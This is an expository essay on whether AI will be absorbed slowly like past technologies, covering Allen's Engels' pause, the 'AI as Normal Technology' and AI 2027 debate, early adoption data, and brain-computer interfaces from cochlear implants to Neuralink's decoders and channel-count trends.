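A society can absorb an invention and still treat the people living through the change badly. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared British output per worker with the real wage (the wage adjusted for the cost of living). Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 per cent, but the real wage by only 12 per cent. Allen named the gap after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the condition of the English working class. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage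 by 123 per cent, so by 1900 wages had closed most of the gap.

The worst period was 1800 to 1830, when real wages did not grow, according to Allen's figures. Someone who started work at fifteen in 1800 would have been forty-five before average pay began to rise.

Allen explains both the pause and the recovery with a model of economic growth that starts from one equation:

Y = f(AL, K, T)

Y is national output, L is the number of workers, K is the stock of capital such as buildings and machines, and T is land. A is the level of technology, which multiplies what each worker can do. The inventions of the Industrial Revolution raised A, but at first there was not enough capital to make full use of them, so the profit rate rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Profits also rose from 20 per cent of national income to more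 than 40 per cent.

In the model, savings come out of property income, so higher profits pay for more investment. By about the middle of the century, capital had caught up with what the new technology required, and from then on wages rose roughly in line with productivity.

Gregory Clark thinks that wages grew faster and output more slowly than in the figures Allen uses, which would make workers the winners. Allen finds Clark's data unconvincing. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees with Allen that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output per worker, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Wages kept up with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers produced, but not when measured against the prices of what they bought. Factory owners were therefore less to blame for the slow growth in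 workers' purchasing power.

The pause in wage growth may not be a one-off either. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, Allen (2021) finds that average real wages in Britain and the United States were also flat after 1970, as the economy shifted to services, and that wage inequality rose in both periods.

Wages recovered in Allen's model because employers with more machines still needed people to work with them. If machines could do nearly all the work, employers would have little need for people, just as they had little need for horses once engines could pull the loads. The recovery after 1840 is therefore better evidence about AI that helps workers than about AI that could replace most of them.

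### AI as a normal technology

The most influential case that AI will follow the course of electricity is "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. They expect AI to have profound effects, but over decades.

AI as Normal Technology predicts that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, as a September 2025 guide to the thesis explains. People often mistake it for a claim that AI progress is about to stall. The guide describes as puzzling that readers warmed to the thesis after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, since neither a single weak product nor a single breakthrough is evidence for or against it.

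Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into stages. In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, creating a new large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is invention. Using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and convincing law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. They split diffusion into early adoption by individual users and adaptation by organisations and institutions. The table is based on Narayanan's talk at a World Bank conference, in *AI as Normal Technology*.

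| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation, meaning useful products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and some uses have to be safe first |
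| Adaptation | Software tailored closely to each person | Economic indicators | Firms have to reorganise, and laws and norms have to change |

Benchmarks measure only the first stage. AI can pass the bar exam, but Narayanan remarked that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. The later stages also slow the earlier ones. He thinks AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

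Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often requires many people to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious to everyone. Brown and Duguid, in their reply to Joy, welcomed institutional delay because it slows dangerous technology, but as air traffic control shows, it also holds back useful technology.

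Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it control, what information it can get, and which laws and rivals constrain it. Many of these limits lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. This is why they gave little space to recursive self-improvement in the original essay. If they are right, the software loop could speed up greatly inside the laboratories while life outside changed at its usual pace.

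They add that the limits "should be" external, and say that this makes their thesis partly a recommendation. But people can also lift the limits they impose. A company removes some of these limits when it gives an AI system its passwords and budget, even if the system's design has not improved.

A "normal" technology can still be disruptive. Ethan Zuckerman wrote in Prospect that neither electricity nor the internet created a new species or required a thorough overhaul of laws, economies and politics. He is clearly right about the species, but the rest is too reassuring if the comparison includes industrialisation as a whole, which led Americans to write antitrust law and left British workers waiting decades for a pay rise. In a 2026 interview for Persuasion, Yascha Mounk suggested to Narayanan that a change on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal", even if it takes decades.

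### How far they claim to see

The 2025 essay describes a world in which AI is far more advanced than it is today. Narayanan and Kapoor say they "do not know" what comes after that. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. This limit is sensible for policy advice, but it means that their thesis covers only the world before any Singularity and cannot rule one out later in the century.

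Their 2026 statements make the condition more prominent. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul that July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". His example of what might cause one is recursive self-improvement, which he thinks people should take seriously, though he is not very worried about it. In the 2025 guide, they had acknowledged only in a footnote that self-improvement would make the thesis more likely to be wrong.

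Some evidence supports his lack of worry. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's index of essays, lists two case studies from summer 2026 on whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. The agents did all the engineering on research questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and they are weak evidence of what the next models will do.

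Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument from 2026 is about jobs. Software engineering is a hard test for it because AI is most advanced there, programmers have adopted it exceptionally fast, and few regulations stand in the way. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe such work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which people decide what to build, write it, and get it into use. AI compresses the middle layer, but they argue that better capabilities alone will not automate the other two.

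They conclude that there will be no wave of mass layoffs once AI reaches some threshold. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) highlights their use of layoff notices in New York, where since March 2025 employers have been able to tick a box to disclose that AI was involved. This is weak evidence, because a company may prefer not to tell the state that it is replacing people with software. The "sandwich" is more persuasive as a description of current work than as a permanent limit. Deciding and delivering need judgement and knowledge of the customer, and it is not obvious why a sufficiently capable AI system could never have these.

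### Where the comparison with electricity may fail

Electrification required power stations, cables and new buildings, whereas a company that trains a better model can offer it to hundreds of millions of people on the same day. People who expect rapid diffusion often mention that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using it every week.

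Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deployment is different from diffusion, which depends less on access to a tool than on how long people use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but that figure includes uses such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

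Narayanan and Kapoor also dismiss the two-month record as a count of curious early users, and point out that ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. This was a poor argument in late 2025, because curiosity does not explain why hundreds of millions of people come back every week. They give a better explanation of why AI feels so fast. People who got the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while prices fell and websites multiplied. With AI, people have to decide whether to adopt each new use as soon as they hear of it, even if they mostly decide not to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

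A more serious objection is that AI might do some of the adapting itself, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the argument that highly capable systems could adjust to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. A firm could then take on an AI system much as it takes on a new employee, without reorganising first.

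This would shorten the learning curves in the third row of the table. It would do less for the fourth row, since a system that understands a hospital perfectly still needs permission to treat patients. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up work that earlier technology had already made fast, while regulation or other outside constraints slow the rest. They think AI may feed an arms race in law and science. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use it to write longer briefs, neither client is better off. In 2025 OpenAI was still sending engineers to help customers such as John Deere, the farm machinery maker, use its models.

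New firms could avoid some of these obstacles because they have no old layout to replace. The rise in one-person firms in 2026 may be an early example. But new firms also need licences, and an economy changes slowly if it depends on new firms displacing old ones.

The objection that matters most for the Singularity is that AI may act with some independence, as an agent rather than a tool. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, calls the original essay one of the wisest pieces he has read about AI, then asks what happens if it is wrong. He writes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. AI that improves itself would have no precedent among the technologies Narayanan and Kapoor list. Vinge also thought such AI would be unprecedented.

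Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in charge, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that they say this division of labour does not apply to superintelligent AI, an idea they regard as incoherent in its usual form. If they are wrong and a superintelligence is possible, the history of electricity is little guide to how people would live with one.

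### What the two camps agree on

The best-known opposing view is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems automate AI research, and think superintelligence may well follow within a decade. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, participants failed to find strong disagreements about the near future. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought members of both groups together to write down where they agreed. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk that November, lists eleven points of agreement.

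Much of the list depends on the idea of "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Both sides use the term for AI systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology. When it takes over one task, people will move to another, and something else will become the bottleneck. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all.

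The two sides largely agree about how far the electricity comparison applies, but they disagree about whether a laboratory can build strong AGI. *AI 2027* argues that a laboratory can, largely by automating its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI would have to develop through long contact with the real world, which would limit the pace. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sums up their position by asking what happens if AGI "can't be developed in an ivory tower".

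They made some joint predictions for the next few years:

- AI systems may beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- In 2029, AI systems may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight on an ordinary website.
- In early 2029, people will probably still do most jobs, and AI systems will not be able to discover new science independently.

The last of these may already be in trouble if the proofs in OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers hold up, although mathematics needs no laboratory.

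They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave in line with human values and expectations. Both think AI systems should not control critical systems on their own, and both want outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. They also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion inside a company, which they think would be dangerous. So people who expect AI to be absorbed like electricity still want some precautions that nobody needed for electric motors.

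### What the figures show so far

Both camps expect AI to have modest economic effects before strong AGI, so modest effects in 2026 cannot show which camp is right. The figures can still show whether AI has so far followed the same course as electricity.

The small share of working time spent using AI fits slow absorption well. In his World Bank talk, Narayanan said that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. He put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. By these estimates, an hour of work with AI yields about a quarter more than an hour without it, a useful improvement but in a very small part of the working week. The figures date from 2025, before the latest AI agents.

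A study of programmers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, supports the idea of the sandwich. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads showed no corresponding increase. Gains were limited in roughly the same way when factories first added electric power to an old process. A 30 per cent rise in releases is still a large effect for such a young technology.

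McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, shows the same gap between adopting a technology and gaining from it inside large companies. Among firms with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 per cent were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. The survey relies on what firms report about themselves, and firms that are still paying for a reorganisation may see the costs before the benefits.

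The national statistics looked ordinary too. Thompson noted in May 2026 that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, who had recently seemed vulnerable. Low overall unemployment can hide losses in particular groups, such as people looking for their first job.

Hundreds of millions of people gained access to AI and first used it within three years, much faster than electricity spread. Businesses are also adopting AI faster than the history of electricity would suggest. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported Census Bureau figures showing that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. If that rate continued, half of all firms would use AI in less than five years. Electric motors took two decades to go from under 5 per cent of factory power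 to about half.

A firm that gives AI one small task may count as a user, while David's figure covers all the mechanical power in manufacturing, so the two measures are not equivalent. A fairer comparison would use the share of work that AI does, which was still small in 2025. The evidence suggests that the early stages of absorption have become much faster, but the late stage, in which firms reorganise and profits follow, has sped up less or not at all.

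People who expect rapid change can accept all of this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that, based on history, we should expect a lag even for technologies that turn out to be transformative. A shrinking gap between what new models can do and what firms get out of them would be a more telling sign, especially if the models themselves were handling their integration into firms. The two camps have been working together on measures that could distinguish in advance between the futures they expect. Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their testing project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early warning system for AI agents that cross the thresholds needed for large real-world effects.

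### Harm that does not wait for adoption

Slow diffusion protects people mainly from effects that depend on many organisations changing how they work. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 reply to Thompson. They write that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology. A criminal with a capable model, for example, does not need to retrain staff or get a regulator's approval.

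Their case for safety therefore rests instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. When computer worms first spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down major shopping websites. Society responded with better browsers and operating systems, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported weaknesses. Tools that find software flaws on a scale no person can match have been freely available for years, and they ended up helping defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to prepare in the same way for attacks that use AI, for instance by helping hospitals and power grid operators find weaknesses in their systems and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

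The two men do not expect this to happen by itself. For a time the worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and schools, hospitals and small government agencies are still poorly defended. Preparation needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and they say the American government is not known for being good at any of these. They also expect models that anyone can download to trail the most advanced ones by only a few months, which is much less time than factories had to adapt to the electric motor.

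## How far people and machines have already merged

When a society absorbs an invention, people usually change how they work but the invention stays outside their bodies, whereas Kurzweil expects AI to go inside the body. Merging is a matter of degree. The loosest form, using external tools, is thousands of years old and now includes notebooks and phones. Medical implants are a closer form because they act directly on the nervous system. A brain-computer interface links the brain to a computer by reading the brain's signals or sending signals into it. Whole brain emulation, also called mind uploading, means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain, with no biological part left.

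### Tools outside the head

People who think merging with technology is nothing new often cite writing as an early example. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from around 370 BC, Socrates tells how the god Theuth offered writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus replied that people would become forgetful because they would rely on marks outside themselves, and that they would seem wise without being wise. He was probably right about memory, since few people today can recite hours of verse. But writing also lets people use far more knowledge than anyone could memorise.

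In a 1998 paper, *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that some tools are literally part of the mind. In their example, Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the information he needs in a notebook, looks up the address in it and goes there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, they see no reason to call it something else when part of it happens outside.

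Clark and Chalmers set conditions for counting a tool as part of the mind. Otto always has the notebook with him, can find things in it easily, and trusts it without checking. He also accepted each entry as true when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this was necessary. A phone meets the first two conditions at least as well as the notebook, but a chatbot does worse on the other two because its answers can be wrong and are often new to the user.

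Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, critics of the idea, replied that a thing can be closely connected to someone's thinking without being part of it. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, describe a common distinction between tools and true enhancements. An enhancement changes how a person functions, whereas a tool such as a calculator does the arithmetic for people without making them better at it.

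In a 2025 paper, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested what happens to people's own abilities when AI does some of the work. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics. Some had only their books and notes, some could use an ordinary chatbot, and some had a version that gave hints written by teachers and held back the answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutoring version by 127 per cent. In an exam without any help, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who had used the tutoring version did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

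Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic found a similar effect in adults in early 2026. They asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, those who had been given the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code.

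Both studies measured how well people learned new material over a short period, so they cannot show that AI damages memory in general, but they suggest that Thamus had a point. Otto's notebook replaced a memory he had already lost, while the pupils let AI do the work they needed to practise in order to learn.

### The first million implants

A cochlear implant connects person and machine much more closely. A microphone and processor behind the ear divide sound into frequency bands and send the result to a thread in the inner ear that usually carries 12 to 22 electrodes. The electrodes stimulate the auditory nerve, and with practice most users can understand speech. NDTV's *Why Brain Implants Are More Than A Sci-Fi Fantasy* explains that patients have had such devices since the 1960s and that the devices connect to the nerve rather than to the brain itself.

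Cochlear implants met fierce opposition. When the US Food and Drug Administration approved an implant for children as young as two in 1990, the National Association of the Deaf condemned the decision on scientific, procedural and ethical grounds. Many deaf people see themselves as a community with its own language. They objected to surgery on children too young to decide for themselves, and feared that the community would shrink. By 2000 the association had softened its position and accepted implants as one choice among several. Fan-Gang Zeng, who studies hearing, estimated that the number of implants passed one million in 2022, about sixty years after the first attempts.

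The cochlear implant is a good example of a society absorbing a device that many people found threatening. It is weaker evidence about the merging Kurzweil has in mind, because it restores a sense that most people already have, and its users go on thinking with the same brain as before.

### How an implant turns signals into commands

Most brain-computer interfaces are for people who can no longer move or speak. New Humanist's *The new age of the cyborg?* explains that many implants read the motor cortex, the part of the brain that plans and carries out voluntary movements. After a spinal injury, this area still produces commands, but damaged nerve fibres cannot carry them to the muscles. The implant picks up the commands before they reach the injury.

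Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016, makes the best-known device, the N1. It is about the size of an American quarter and sits in a hole in the skull. A robot sews its 64 threads, each thinner than a human hair, into the brain. The threads carry 1,024 electrodes, which record the small voltage spikes nearby neurons produce when they fire.

The software typically counts the spikes on each channel many times a second. A program called a decoder then turns the counts into a command. The simplest kind of decoder adds up the counts after giving each channel a weight:

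v = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

In this formula, v is the horizontal speed of a cursor, f₁ to fₙ are the firing rates on the n channels, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. A second sum with different weights gives the vertical speed. To find the weights, the software shows a moving target, which the user imagines following. It then calculates the weights that best reproduce the target's movement from the recorded firing. If a neuron fires most when the user tries to move right, its channel gets a large positive weight in the horizontal sum. Modern decoders use neural networks, which learn from examples in a similar way but can find more complicated patterns.

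The weights go out of date because electrodes shift and the recorded activity changes. According to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026), Neuralink's users spent about 55 minutes a week on average on recalibration. The company then trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings, mostly unlabeled, to learn which patterns stay stable. For some users this cut calibration from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week, and in one test a decoder still worked about twenty months after its last calibration. These are Neuralink's own results, but they are a good example of AI improving an implant without changing the hardware.

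Speech decoders usually work in two stages. A neural network estimates which sounds the user is trying to make, and a language model then chooses the most likely words. The system decodes attempts to speak, which is much easier than decoding thoughts in general. Some of its accuracy comes from the language model's guesses.

### Who had an implant in late 2026

Very few people had a brain-computer interface implant. Forlini (2026), in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*, counted about 26 users of Neuralink's device and 15 people with one from its rival Synchron, whose implant reaches the brain through a blood vessel and needs no hole in the skull. Four days later, Neuralink gave its own total as more than 30. Reporter.gr's *Οι επενδυτές στρέφονται μαζικά στα εγκεφαλικά εμφυτεύματα που διαβάζουν τη σκέψη*, relaying the Financial Times, reported that fewer than 200 people worldwide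 had ever received any such implant. That figure includes people who had one only briefly, such as Jasaun Knight, who used his in a trial lasting a few days around brain cancer surgery.

People who keep their implants can benefit greatly. Seven people had surgery in London between October and December 2025, according to the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. One of them, a medical student named Sebastian Gomez, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which summarises the company's announcements.

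No such implant was on sale in the United States in November 2026. That month Neuralink announced that the FDA had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, which companies use to seek permission to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA had approved the trial but not the implant. The first participants will be people paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026) reports that each participant is expected to take part for about 24 months, and that the FDA's review could then take 12 to 18 months. Even if every participant had surgery early in 2027, Neuralink would be unlikely to have permission to sell the implant before 2030.

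China moved faster. 钱 (2026), in *成立半年融资近6亿元，超声脑机接口能否“弯道超车*, reported that the Chinese regulator had approved an implant made by Neuracle, then the country's only approved implantable brain-computer interface. The device's eight electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain, and it controls a powered glove that helps people with spinal injuries grip things. Keeping the electrodes out of the brain tissue probably makes the device safer, but they pick up much less detail than Neuralink's threads.

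Keeping an implant working has also been difficult. Noland Arbaugh, paralysed since a 2016 accident, received the first N1 in January 2024. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* reported that as many as 870 of his electrodes had come loose. Engineers changed the software to make better use of the rest, and his control of the cursor recovered. Musk said that roughly 400 of the second patient's 1,024 electrodes were providing signals. Neuralink says that signals improved in 18 of the 20 participants who followed Arbaugh, and that the device has caused no serious harm to anyone. Independent researchers cannot check either claim until fuller trial results are available.

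In October 2026 Neuralink's engineers connected one participant's implant to an agent run by Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that the participant could give the agent tasks to do on a computer. He also phoned his wife and spoke in a synthetic voice. Neuralink has not published figures on how reliably this works.

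In *The Merge*, Vance calls Arbaugh the closest thing we have to a cyborg. A user who directs an AI agent with his brain sounds closer still, but the N1 only records brain activity, so it does the job of a keyboard or microphone. The user still receives the agent's output through his eyes and ears.

### The best results for speech and typing

In the university studies, participants typically try to say or write sentences shown on a screen, and researchers compare the decoder's output with the original text. Francis Willett's team at Stanford, Sean Metzger's at the University of California, San Francisco, and Nicholas Card's at the University of California, Davis, each published results from one paralysed volunteer in a peer-reviewed journal. Neuralink announced its own figures. *«Телепатия»* (2026) repeats the company's speech result, which one participant reached in his first week.

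| Team and year | Method | Words per minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett, 2021 | Imagined handwriting | about 18 | 6 per cent of letters, before autocorrection |
| Willett, 2023 | Attempted speech, 125,000-word vocabulary | 62 | 24 per cent of words |
| Metzger, 2023 | Attempted speech, vocabulary of about 1,000 words | 78 | 25 per cent of words |
| Card, 2024 | Attempted speech, 125,000-word vocabulary | 32 | 2.5 per cent of words |
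| Neuralink, January 2026 | Typing with ten imagined fingers | up to 40 | not given |
| Neuralink, October 2026 | Attempted speech, 125,000-word vocabulary | 75 | 5.8 per cent of words |

If Neuralink's latest figure holds up, its system is as fast as those in the 2023 studies and close to Card's in accuracy, which would be rapid progress for three years. But the evidence for Card's system is much better. A man with ALS used it for more than 248 hours of conversation over about eight months, whereas Neuralink's figure comes from a company announcement about one person's first week. Neuralink's prototype also has no scientific or regulatory certification, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026).

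Neuralink compares 75 words a minute to ordinary conversation, but people usually talk about twice as fast, so even the fastest implants are still slower than speech. Musk predicts that within a few years implants will be far faster than any human speech or typing.

### Ten bits per second

Better implants may not be able to overcome the slow rate at which people express information through their behaviour. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated this rate in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which makes the typist's rate about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in people talking,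 playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. They estimated that the senses take in about a billion bits per second.

They concluded that a faster connection to the brain would not help much, because the brain would have little more to send. They predicted that Musk would communicate with his computer at about 10 bits per second and suggested he could use a telephone instead. Neuralink's 75 words a minute is a little over 6 bits per second by their method.

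Neuralink's best result for moving a cursor is 11.32 bits per second, from a participant known as P15. The usual test shows a grid of N squares and asks the user to select one after another. The score is

B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − I) / t

where C is the number of correct selections, I the number of incorrect ones, and t the time in seconds. On a grid of 30 by 30 squares, each correct selection is worth about 9.8 bits, so P15's score would mean a little more than one correct selection a second. According to Neuralink, an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second. A few implant users are therefore already as good as ordinary people at this task, which is an impressive result for a paralysed person and no advantage for anybody else. The score is not directly comparable with Zheng and Meister's figures for language, since the squares are all equally likely and words are not.

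In a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body. Someone running over rough ground constantly makes quick adjustments that a count of deliberate choices would miss. Language and hand movements may also be poor measures of thought. A person who imagines a face has to describe it feature by feature, but an implant that read the image directly might send much more at once. No one has built such an implant, and nobody knows how detailed the image in the brain is.

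Paradromics, another implant company, reports in *Think Fast* that its device transferred more than 200 bits per second. The company played sequences of tones to sheep and measured how well the implant's recordings identified the tones. This shows that an implant can carry information about what a brain is hearing faster than people usually express information, but not that anyone could deliberately send 200 bits per second.

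So the limit of 10 bits per second probably applies to conscious, deliberate communication, but may not apply to every possible link between brain and machine. Kurzweil's forecast depends on a link in which the machine takes part in thinking before the person has put anything into words. That would probably require reading from and writing to far more neurons than any current implant reaches.

### From a thousand channels to a million

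In a 2011 paper, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording examined 56 studies going back to the 1950s and found that the number of neurons scientists could record at the same time had doubled about every 7.4 years. With later recordings included, the doubling time seems slightly shorter, perhaps six years. The number of electrodes in human implants has grown at a similar pace. The first participant in the BrainGate trial had 96 in 2004, and Arbaugh had 1,024 twenty years later, a doubling about every six years.

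Reaching a million channels, a thousand times as many as Neuralink has now, would take about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If the number of channels doubles every seven years, that would take about 70 years, until the late 2090s, or 60 years if it doubles every six. Reaching all of the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 26 doublings, or more than 180 years at seven years each.

On the historical trend, an implant would have about 4,000 channels in 2040, by which time Kurzweil expects non-biological intelligence to be ahead of biological intelligence. To reach a million channels by 2045, his date for the Singularity, the number would have to double about every 23 months, roughly the pace that computer chips kept up for decades. Channel counts can overstate progress toward his forecast, because an electrode may record no usable neuron, but they can also understate it, because a good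 decoder can do a lot with few neurons.

The number of users might grow much faster than the number of channels. Neuralink went from seven users to 26 in about a year. It is very unlikely to keep multiplying at that rate, which would give it a million users in about eight years, because surgeons and regulators would both have to keep up. Growth from a handful of trial participants is also weak evidence of later demand. Vogels's *The mind becomes readable* cites a 2024 YouGov survey in which one person in five overall, but only 11 per cent of Americans, said they would consider a brain implant.

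Physical limits help explain why the number of channels has increased so slowly. Every thread pushes brain tissue aside, and the electronics must not heat the brain by much more than a degree. More channels also produce more data. A thousand channels, sampled 20,000 times a second at ten bits a sample, produce 200 million bits per second before compression, and a million channels would produce 200 billion.

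Several things could break the trend:

- Neuralink said in 2025 that it planned implants with more than 25,000 channels by 2028. That would be over four doublings in four years, although companies often miss such dates.
- Microscopes have already passed a million neurons. In 2021 Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory recorded about that many in a mouse, by making its neurons glow when active. The method needs genetically altered neurons and a window in the skull, and it is slower than an electrode.
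- New neurons could replace the wires. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design in which neurons grown outside the body sit on the surface of the brain and grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read them, and light would send signals back.
- AI might speed up the research itself, as it has already improved decoders.

The last of these matters most for the argument about the Singularity. A very capable AI system might design a better interface in a few years, and then the historical trend would be a poor guide. But runaway technological change would then come before merging, which reverses Kurzweil's order. However quickly the AI designed the interface, people would still need surgery, trials and time to heal, and that delay may weaken the hope that merging will help people keep up with AI.

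### Interfaces without brain surgery

Few healthy people would let a surgeon open their skull so they could use a computer slightly faster, so some companies are looking for ways to connect to the brain without doing that. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, raised $252 million from OpenAI and other investors in January 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* reports that the company plans to use ultrasound instead of electrodes to reach more neurons. Ultrasound travels deep into tissue and can track changes in blood flow, which rises where neurons are active. But blood flow takes a second or more to respond, and bone weakens and distorts the signal. Merge Labs hopes to avoid the delay by using molecules that would let ultrasound detect neural activity more directly, but it has not yet shown that this works in people.

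The Chinese company Gestala wants to start by using ultrasound on the brain to treat chronic pain, which is easier because it does not require reading individual neurons. It hopes for regulatory approval in the first half of 2028.

Meta has worked on reading the brain from outside. In summer 2026, as Vogels describes, its researchers and several European laboratories recorded the brain's faint magnetic fields while people typed. Their decoder got 61 per cent of words right after training on 90 hours of recordings, and it kept improving with more data. This is remarkable for a method that needs no surgery, but it is far from useful. Almost four words in ten were wrong, against about one in seventeen for Neuralink's announced speech result. The volunteers were also moving their fingers, so a keyboard would have captured their words more accurately. The scanner is also large and normally stands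 in a room shielded from outside magnetic fields.

Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, expects interfaces of this kind to be part of daily life by the end of the decade. Nothing so far suggests this is likely for anything beyond simple commands. The skull weakens the brain's electrical signals and blurs together those from neighbouring areas, and a better decoder cannot recover information that never reached the sensor.

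### Nanorobots

In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a company with an idea related to the blood-cell-sized robots in his forecast. Oreskovic (2026) explains in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that users would inhale nanoparticles through the nose, and magnetic coils in a cap would use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Subsense has raised $27 million and is testing parts of the system, including in mice. The cap it showed the press was a non-working mock-up. The particles would not be robots, because the cap would control them entirely.

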